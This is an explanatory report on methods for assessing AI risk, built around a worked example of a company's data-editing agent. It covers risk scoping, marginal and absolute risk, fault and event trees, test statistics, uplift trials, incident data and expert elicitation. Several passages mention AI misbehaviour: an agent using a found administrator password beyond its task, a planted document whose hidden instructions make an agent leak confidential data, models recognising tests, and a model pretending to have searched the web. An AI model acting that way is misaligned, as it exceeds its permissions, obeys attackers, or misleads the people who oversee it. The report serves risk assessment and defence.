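| Case | SB 53 | EU systemic risk | Anthropic's usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Yes | Probably | Unclear, since 60 deaths may be too few |
| A criminal closely supervises a model in a cyberattack that costs $2 billion | Apparently not | Possibly | Probably not |
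| Many businesses use one model and unfairly reject the same group of applicants | No | Possibly | No |
| Automated research upsets the balance of power between states, without any single accident | No | Possibly | Yes |
| The software company's agent permanently deletes 5,000 customers' records | No | Unlikely | No |

The software company's worst accident falls outside all three. The company has to write its own scope, because it would find nothing to report if it borrowed one from a catastrophic-risk policy.

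### The baseline

*Baseline risk* is the risk that would exist without the AI system under assessment. If the agent takes over the editing that the company's staff now do by hand, it will prevent some of their mistakes and make some of its own, so overall risk could fall.

Under SB 53, a model's output does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can find substantially the same information in a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. This baseline of public information includes a recipe in a library but not one that only a rival company's chatbot gives out. A developer therefore cannot excuse its own model by showing that a rival's gives out the same recipe.

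Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead fixes a date for one of its comparisons. For judging whether a model could stand in for scarce weapons experts, it offers a reference point of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date helps reveal gradual increases in risk. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 10%, the risk would grow to 2.6 times its original level, but each comparison with the previous model would show only a 10% increase.

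But a fixed baseline gets harder to observe over time. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as people build AI into their ordinary work. Researchers may then have to measure *uplift*, the increase in what people can do with an AI system, by recruiting participants and comparing those who have the system with those who don't.

### Marginal and absolute risk

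Anthropic's February report assesses each danger in two ways. *Marginal risk* is the risk that the company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. *Absolute risk* is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Both are residual risks, since they take account of safeguards. (Other researchers use "marginal risk" to mean uplift over a world without AI, which can be a much larger quantity.)

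Suppose ten developers offer models with the same dangerous capability. An attacker asks all ten services for help, and each independently has a 30% chance of helping. The attacker has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if at least one service helps, and no chance otherwise. The probability that at least one helps is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so the chance of a disaster is about 9.7%.

If one developer withdraws its model, the probability that at least one of the other nine helps is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%, so the chance of a disaster falls only from 9.7% to 9.6%. Each developer's marginal risk is about 0.12 percentage points, and each can truthfully report that it makes almost no difference. The ten marginal risks add up to 1.2 points, an eighth of the actual risk. No developer's figure includes the rest, because each takes the other nine as given. The absolute risk in Anthropic's sense is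 9.7%.

Safeguards follow the same pattern. If one developer cuts its safeguards' failure rate from 30% to 3%, the chance of a disaster falls by 0.11 percentage points. If all ten developers do it, it falls to 2.6%.

A developer's marginal contribution to risk also depends on when it is measured. The first developer to release such a model raised the risk from zero to 3%, but once nine others have followed, that same developer can put its contribution at 0.12 percentage points. A marginal analysis can therefore justify keeping a model on the market that would have looked far too dangerous to release.

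There is still a good case for using marginal risk. A developer controls only its own decisions, and withdrawing its model would lower the risk by only 0.12 points. It must weigh that small gain against any benefits its users would lose. Withdrawal could even increase the risk if attackers who would otherwise have spent their time on a well-guarded service went straight to a badly guarded one. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An earlier version of its policy committed it to keeping absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company has dropped that commitment, though it acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

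A marginal risk analysis is weakest where it assumes that other developers will carry on regardless. Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But competitors may copy a release or follow a pause, and a government may intervene when a leading developer admits that the danger is high. A developer that ignores these reactions will misjudge its own effect. It may also know little about its competitors' safeguards.

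Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution is small. If it uses low marginal risk to justify going ahead while absolute risk is high, it must also compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits and describe its efforts to alert the public. When the marginal argument is a major part of the justification, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a way for the company to signal concern about the industry as a whole.

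Developers should publish both figures, because a government can change the behaviour of all ten developers at once. If it saw only the marginal risks, all ten reports would be reassuring despite a 9.7% chance of disaster.

The software company can mostly ignore the distinction. Its competitors' agents have no access to its customers' records, so they would not cause the same losses if the company kept its own agent off the market.

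### From a hazard to a scenario

"The agent deletes data" names a hazard and is too vague to assess. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a well-formed scenario should state the initiating hazard, the conditions that have to hold beforehand, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. The company could write one like this:

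> A customer asks the agent to remove duplicate invoices. The agent has write access to the customer's whole invoice table, misreads the request and deletes the originals. Nobody reviews the deletion. The nightly backup stopped two weeks ago without anyone noticing, so the customer permanently loses two weeks of invoices.

Staff can investigate each step. For instance, they can check how often customers make such requests and whether anyone gets an alert when the backup stops. More detail is not always better. Jackson and colleagues report scepticism among workshop experts about very detailed models, which need more data than anyone has and can give a false sense of accuracy.

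### Fault trees

A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works back to its causes. The Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. For the company's agent, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Put the harm, or "top event", at the top. Here a customer permanently loses records.
2. Ask what would directly bring it about. The main store must lose the records *and* the backup must be unable to restore them. The analyst joins these with an AND gate, because the harm needs both.
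3. Do the same for each cause. The main store loses records if the agent deletes them, *or* overwrites them, *or* runs a command that wipes the store and the backup together. The backup is useless if it had stopped running, *or* had already copied the damage, *or* that same command wiped it. These are OR gates, because any one cause is enough.
4. Stop at events whose frequency somebody can observe or estimate.

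The analyst then looks for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm. This tree has five, and four of them are pairs, such as a deletion and a stopped backup. The fifth is a single event, the command that wipes both stores. The company can eliminate it by denying the agent access to the backup server, and can see that this is worth doing without estimating any probabilities.

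Drawing the gates also shows where a scenario is ambiguous. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* sketches a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It combines one AND and two ORs without showing how they group, so the reader cannot tell whether amplification by a platform would be enough on its own. An analyst would have to settle the grouping before calculating a probability.

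### Event trees

An *event tree* runs forward from an initiating event. At each later point the analyst asks whether something happens or a safeguard works, and draws a branch for each answer. The company's event tree looks like this in words:

1. The agent receives a task for which it has write access.
2. It either takes a destructive action or does not. If it does not, the branch ends with no records lost.
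3. After a destructive action, the backup either works or fails. If it works, staff restore the records, and the customer has gone without them for a while.
4. If the backup fails, the branch ends in a lasting loss.

The probability at each branch depends on the path that leads to it. For the backup, the company needs the chance of failure *given that the agent has just done something destructive*. If the agent can reach the backup, that chance may be far higher than on an ordinary night. Analysts often combine the two methods here, using a fault tree to work out how likely the safeguard is to fail.

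"A lasting loss" could mean the loss of one customer's invoices or, in the worst accident, the records of all 5,000 customers, so the company should split that last branch by size before it assigns a severity. The scope also affects the middle outcome, because a week-long outage that staff eventually repair would not count as harm if the company counted only permanent losses.

### Bow-ties, and what trees miss

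A *bow-tie diagram* joins the two methods around one critical event, such as "the agent destroys records". A fault tree on the left shows the causes and the safeguards that could prevent the event, and an event tree on the right shows the consequences and the safeguards that could limit the damage. For the company, narrow permissions belong on the left and the backup on the right. The diagram makes it easy to see when nearly all the safeguards are on one side.

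Trees work best when parts fail in ways that engineers already know, but attackers learn from failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes an attacker who uses a hundred failed phishing attempts to design the next one, so an analyst who treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual success. Defenders adapt too, but Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models are snapshots of one attack against one set of defences.

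Some accidents involve no broken part. Analysts can look for these with *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which involves mapping who or what controls each process, what feedback they get, and which of their actions would be unsafe in the circumstances. Suppose the software company's approval screen shows staff only the first ten records the agent proposes to delete. The agent follows its instruction and the screen works as designed, but the employee approves a deletion that removes thousands of records. A fault tree could include this, but an analyst who checks a list of components for failures might miss it.

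### A systematic search for hazards

All these diagrams need somebody to think of a starting event or a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues try to make that step systematic by adapting *probabilistic risk assessment*, the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace and quantify possible accidents. Their assessors go through a catalogue with four main categories:

- *capabilities*, or what the system can do
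- *domain knowledge*, such as what it knows about biology or computer security
- *affordances*, the inputs, permissions and surroundings that let it act
- *impact domains*, the parts of people's lives, society or nature that it could harm

The catalogue has five levels, which narrow from these categories to individual hazards. The hazards at the lowest level are only examples, and assessors have to add their own. They can draw on catalogues of cyberattacks, databases of AI incidents, outside experts, and suggestions that language models generate and people then filter.

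For each item, assessors do what Wisakanto and colleagues call a *bottleneck analysis*. They imagine that the item reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. In the software company's case, they might leave the agent's skill unchanged but suppose its permissions extend to every customer. An ordinary misreading could then destroy thousands of customers' records.

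Wisakanto and colleagues also look separately for harm from *incompetence*, where the system fails at something people want, and harm from *competence*, where it succeeds at something they don't want. An agent that misunderstands "remove duplicates" is an example of the first, and an agent that finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to finish a task is an example of the second. They expect hazards from competence to cause the larger harms and consider them harder to test for, because standard tests are designed to detect errors.

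Assessors next consider items in pairs, since two features that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. They then trace each pathway forward from the system and backward from the harm. In one example, an agent can add outside documents to its store of reference material. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the agent retrieves it during a routine query and sends confidential data to a stranger. The software company's agent might be open to a similar attack, because an outsider can write text in an invoice.

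Harm can also grow after it leaves the system. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a small bias in diagnostic software that affects more patients as use increases, then spreads as other healthcare providers adopt similar systems. The same group of patients ends up at a disadvantage almost everywhere, but an assessor who studied a single hospital would see only a minor fault.

Working backward is especially useful for the company. Suppose an assessor starts with a customer who has paid the wrong amount of tax and asks how the agent could have caused it. One possible answer is that the agent changed some figures months ago without deleting anything. Nobody noticed, so nobody restored the data, and by now every backup contains the wrong figures too. The company's event tree covers this only if someone counts a plausible-looking wrong figure as a "destructive action".

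The systematic search has drawbacks. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors can choose a shallow or a deep version, so two assessments by the same method may cover very different ground. The accompanying spreadsheet was still in initial user testing when the paper appeared. The argument for a systematic search is persuasive, but the method does not yet have a record of finding hazards that other methods missed.

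### No list shows that nothing is missing

Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm. Their catalogue shows which kinds of harm the assessors considered, and it can remind them of dangers that people already understand but testing has missed. For dangers nobody has thought of yet, they recommend repeating the assessment and leaving a wide margin for error in the result.

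Leaving out scenarios biases the total expected harm downward, because each one would have added to it. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn that many current estimates may amount to lower bounds. An estimate is a true lower bound only if the analyst has not exaggerated the scenarios that are included. They also say that there is no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where catalogues of attacks are relatively mature.

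A lower bound can show that one pathway is already too dangerous, or that one safeguard prevents more of the listed harm than another, but it cannot show that the total risk is below a limit. The same restriction applies to methods that choose a few representative scenarios, such as the six-step method from the research organisation SaferAI.

The company can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams list them separately. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards, there are 30 in total, and the combined list of 25 is missing about five. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. For hazards, the estimate is probably too low, because two teams with the same training and reading will tend to overlook the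 same things.

Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row at least keeps the gap visible. The company could record there that it found silent changes to figures only by working backward from a tax error, after its event tree had looked complete.

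## What tests and incident records can show about rare harms

For its event tree, the company has to estimate how likely the agent is to take a destructive action. It can run the agent on many tasks, using a copy of the database, and count the tasks in which the agent takes one. If destructive actions are common, their share of the tasks is a good estimate of the rate. If they are rare, the count will probably be zero, and the company has to work out what that implies about the rate.

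### The rule of three

Suppose the agent has the same probability *p* of a destructive action on every task, and the tasks are independent. The chance of a clean run of *n* tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

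p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The company expects 10 million tasks a year, so its runs without failures would imply the following upper bounds.

| Trials without a destructive action | Upper bound on the rate | Destructive actions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
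| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

A test of 3,000 tasks with no destructive actions is still compatible with 10,000 destructive actions a year, although the team that ran it will probably feel confident. How many of those actions cause permanent losses depends on the backup. The true rate may be far lower, possibly zero. The 95% confidence level means that if the rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 5% of such tests would have no destructive actions. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that probability also depends on what the company believed before the test.

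A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one destructive action in 300,000 trials shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 63,000. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new agent and, strictly speaking, should restart the count.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 30 requests, each repeated 100 times. If failure depends mostly on the request, the company effectively has only 30 trials, and as many as 10% of all requests could be dangerous.

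Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it covered and for how long. The company's test might check for deleted records but miss figures the agent silently changed. If the check catches only half of all destructive actions, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

### Why the rate in use may differ

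Even 300,000 trials without a failure are informative only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. Testers often choose difficult tasks, which can exaggerate the failure rate, or tasks that a program can mark, which can understate it. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how their systems might fail, but that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended setting.

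Models can also recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one, but because it might, good behaviour in a recognisable test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

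Some tests have become too easy for leading models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that these models already outperform experts on biology benchmarks. If two models score 97 and 98 out of 100, the test provides almost no evidence about which is more capable, and none about how well either would do on harder tasks. Translating any score into a level of risk requires further assumptions.

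Finally, the rate can change after release. NIST warns that some risks are latent at first and grow as a system evolves. Williams and colleagues found that the typical type of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. If the software company updates its agent every month, each version will do about 830,000 tasks. A month without incidents would put that version's rate below about 1 in 280,000, and combining several months assumes that the updates didn't change the rate.

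### Replaying real use

Williams and colleagues tried to make testing more like real use. They took people's conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how common these would be after release, then checked the forecasts against what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models.

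For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Where a comparison was possible, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The forecasts of the rates themselves were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and their average score was no better than that assumption's.

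The worst forecast was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the real service, which OpenAI may be able to fix. The problem of sample size is harder to fix. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

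Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change files and databases, and an untested agent acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the results of the agent's actions. When the second model had access to the original records and code, another model could barely tell its simulations from real sessions.

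The software company has an easier job because it can restore an old copy of its database and replay last year's requests against it. It should do this before writing any artificial tests. But customers may ask an agent for things they never asked the staff to do, and last year's requests will not include those.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A request that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

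Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures. They call the chance that a request produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each request in a test sample.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
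4. Extend the line to the rarer, more dangerous requests that a larger number of users would be expected to send.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. Under that assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p for the worst request by a constant factor.

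Suppose the software company finds that the most dangerous request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of causing a destructive action, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in requests gives the rest of this table.

| Most dangerous request in | Chance that it causes a destructive action |
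|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2% |
| 10 million (forecast) | 11% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger than that. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but they are weak evidence that the risk is below a particular limit.

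The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source, so it does not cover attackers who learn from failed attempts. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to 10 million, as in the invented table, would extrapolate further than Jones and colleagues did.

The number of runs required is another difficulty. In most of their experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a specified answer directly from the model, without generating thousands of answers. That shortcut isn't available for an agent that takes many steps, so the software company would need tens of thousands of runs to measure a 0.01% chance for a single request.

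Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's probability. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version once in ten. In 500 tries, the altered version produces about 50 harmful answers with an average weight of a thousandth. Adding the weights and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The original would have only about a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer in the same number of tries. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which many deployers lack.

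They also found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A company that tests only one wording of "remove duplicate invoices" therefore has little evidence about other wordings.

### Trials with and without AI

To assess whether a system will help people do harm, researchers need to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the system than without it. Counting the system's own failures is not enough. Researchers decide at random who gets the system, because people who chose to use AI might have done better anyway.

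Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology. In mid-2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. All had internet access, and about half also had leading AI models. The main outcome was completing a core set of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

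The trial's data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, and also with AI multiplying it by 2.6. Only nine people succeeded, too few for a more precise estimate. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial is decent evidence against a tenfold uplift from the models it tested on the tasks it used, but it does not show that there was no uplift.

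Measured uplift depends heavily on which outcome a study uses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices written and computer-based tasks rather than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies in this area, lists that study's result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. This result and a different one from a laboratory study could both be right, since answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

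These trials also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues analyzed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and reported that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They think future trials could find more uplift.

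Trials may also become harder to run as people come to rely on AI. In a trial in early 2025, the research organisation METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. In a second trial, which began that August, ten programmers from the first took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its figures, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most.

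The software company could run a similar comparison for ordinary mistakes by randomly assigning requests to the agent or to its staff. This would show whether the agent makes more mistakes than the people it replaces. It would not show which is more likely to destroy a customer's records, because neither would do so often enough to compare.

### Incident records

Incident databases collect past harms, mostly from news reports. Calculating a rate means dividing the number of harms by the number of uses, but developers seldom publish the number of uses. A database that lists five deletions doesn't show whether they occurred in 50,000 tasks, which would be an alarming rate of one in 10,000, or in 10 million tasks, which would be a rate of one in 2 million.

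Counts of recorded AI incidents are also unreliable. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a lower bound on the true total. News-based databases capture sudden, dramatic events reported in English more often than slow or widespread harm. A rising count may mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. Drug safety researchers have a related problem. Monitoring one group of patients more closely finds more apparent side effects in that group, even if the drug did not cause them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) calls this surveillance bias.

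Legal reporting duties have not yet filled the gaps in incident records. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents. New York's law is due to apply from 2027. The two state laws cover only a few developers and the most serious incidents, and none of the laws requires the authorities to publish the reports.

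Outside estimates of use can sometimes supply the total needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Mengesha and colleagues studied US conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. The share of conversations with such responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, even though their number rose by two-thirds.

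Those figures depend on applying OpenAI's published percentages to every company's chatbots. After roughly accounting for uncertainty in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59% probability on their conclusion that use was rising while harm per use was falling. They could not establish a trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report failed attempts.

The software company will have better data on its own agent, because it can log every task as well as every accident. It should record which version of the agent did each task and regularly check a random sample of tasks for errors, since customers will not report damage they haven't noticed.

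## Getting probabilities from experts, forecasters and language models

The software company needs a rate of destructive actions for its event tree before it releases the agent, but it will have no logs of real use until then. Tests in which the agent takes no destructive actions provide only an upper bound on that rate. When data are this limited, risk analysts use *expert elicitation*, a procedure for asking knowledgeable people for probabilities under rules intended to reduce predictable errors.

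Jackson and colleagues think the growing use of elicitation in AI risk work is partly a response to weak tests. But elicitation can't replace testing, because experts struggle to give informed answers without some data. It is also hard to find experts who know both the field at risk, such as computer security, and how AI systems behave in practice.

### The IDEA protocol

The *IDEA protocol* has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Suppose the company recruits a database engineer, one of its testers and an outside specialist in AI agents. It asks them to estimate the share of tasks on which the agent will take a destructive action, meaning one that would permanently lose data if the backup failed. They answer in numbers, because people understand words such as "unlikely" in very different ways.

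1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the test results and answers alone. A facilitator asks for the lowest plausible rate, the highest plausible rate and a best guess, in that order, and then how confident the expert is that the true rate lies in the range. Asking for the best guess first would tend to pull both ends of the range towards it.
2. *Discuss.* The facilitator shows everybody the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. They look for misread questions and for facts that only one of them knew. They do not have to agree.
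3. *Estimate.* Each expert answers again in private.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator adjusts the ranges to the same level of confidence, such as 90%, and combines the answers by a rule chosen in advance.

In the first round, the best guesses are 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. In the discussion, the experts find that the engineer counted only deleted records, while the outside specialist also counted figures that the agent silently overwrites. They agree to count both. After the second round, the combined estimate has a median of 1 in 100,000 and a 90% interval from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. At 10 million tasks a year, that is about 100 destructive actions a year, with a 90% interval from 10 to 1,000.

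### Choosing an average

The first-round guesses show how much the rule for combining answers matters. Their *arithmetic mean*, or ordinary average, is 3.7 in 100,000, which works out to 370 destructive actions a year. Their *geometric mean*, the cube root of their product, is 1 in 100,000, or 100 a year.

If the company thinks each expert is equally likely to be exactly right, it should expect 370 destructive actions, 333 of which come from the one-in-three chance of 1,000. The geometric mean is a better estimate of the rate if the experts' errors are independent and as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

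A single unusual answer can distort either average. If a fourth expert guessed 1 in 100, the arithmetic mean would rise nearly seventyfold, to about 1 in 400, while the geometric mean would rise less than sixfold, to about 1 in 18,000. But if the fourth expert answered "zero", the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others answered. Neither kind of outlier affects the median much, even when the lone expert has noticed something the others missed. The company should therefore keep the individual answers and the reasons for them alongside any average.

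### A Delphi study of 272 experts

A *Delphi study* also collects private estimates more than once, but the participants never talk. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymous answers and reasons. This stops senior or confident people from swaying the rest, which can happen in an IDEA discussion. Communicating in writing also allows hundreds of people to take part, but it makes misunderstandings harder to clear up.

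*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 types of AI risk. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new AI safeguards, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. The table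 gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% interval for the first figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows the uncertainty about the group's mean. Individual experts' estimates varied much more widely.

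Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. Even with them, all 24 had at least a 5% chance. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into an overall probability, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent, 24 chances of 5% would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The categories also overlap, as an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

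The severity scale is another weakness. An expert could rate a risk "catastrophic" for its financial losses alone, and a $50 billion loss fell into a gap between two levels. The study is more useful for showing which risks most worry specialists than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

### Tournaments and standing panels

In a *forecasting tournament*, participants compete to give the most accurate probabilities, and organisers score their forecasts once the answers are known. The scoring gives participants a reason to be honest and careful, which people usually lack in IDEA and Delphi. But scoring works directly only for questions whose answers will be known soon.

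The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on predicting existential risks from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote an account of it with the institute, says that 169 people took part in a four-stage process. Some were specialists in the risks, and others were *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

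By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The two groups' similar accuracy so far does not show which to believe about those outcomes.

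The institute also surveys a standing panel about AI. The panel had 339 experts when the Forecasting Research Institute launched it in November 2025, and superforecasters and members of the public answer questions too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the survey of May and June 2026 asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities for one that AI causes:

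| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference is more than twelvefold for 2030.

The same survey asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%, so superforecasters are not always less worried than experts.

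Precise question wording lets the organisers decide later who was right, but it can exclude events that seem relevant. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because both models had already been released.

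### Anchoring, optimism and overconfidence

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one encounters. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, point out that the number can come from a colleague, an early analysis or the assessor's own first impression. In IDEA's private first round, the experts don't see one another's numbers, but they can still anchor on a number in the briefing. If the company's briefing opens with an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 from testing, all three experts may start from that figure.

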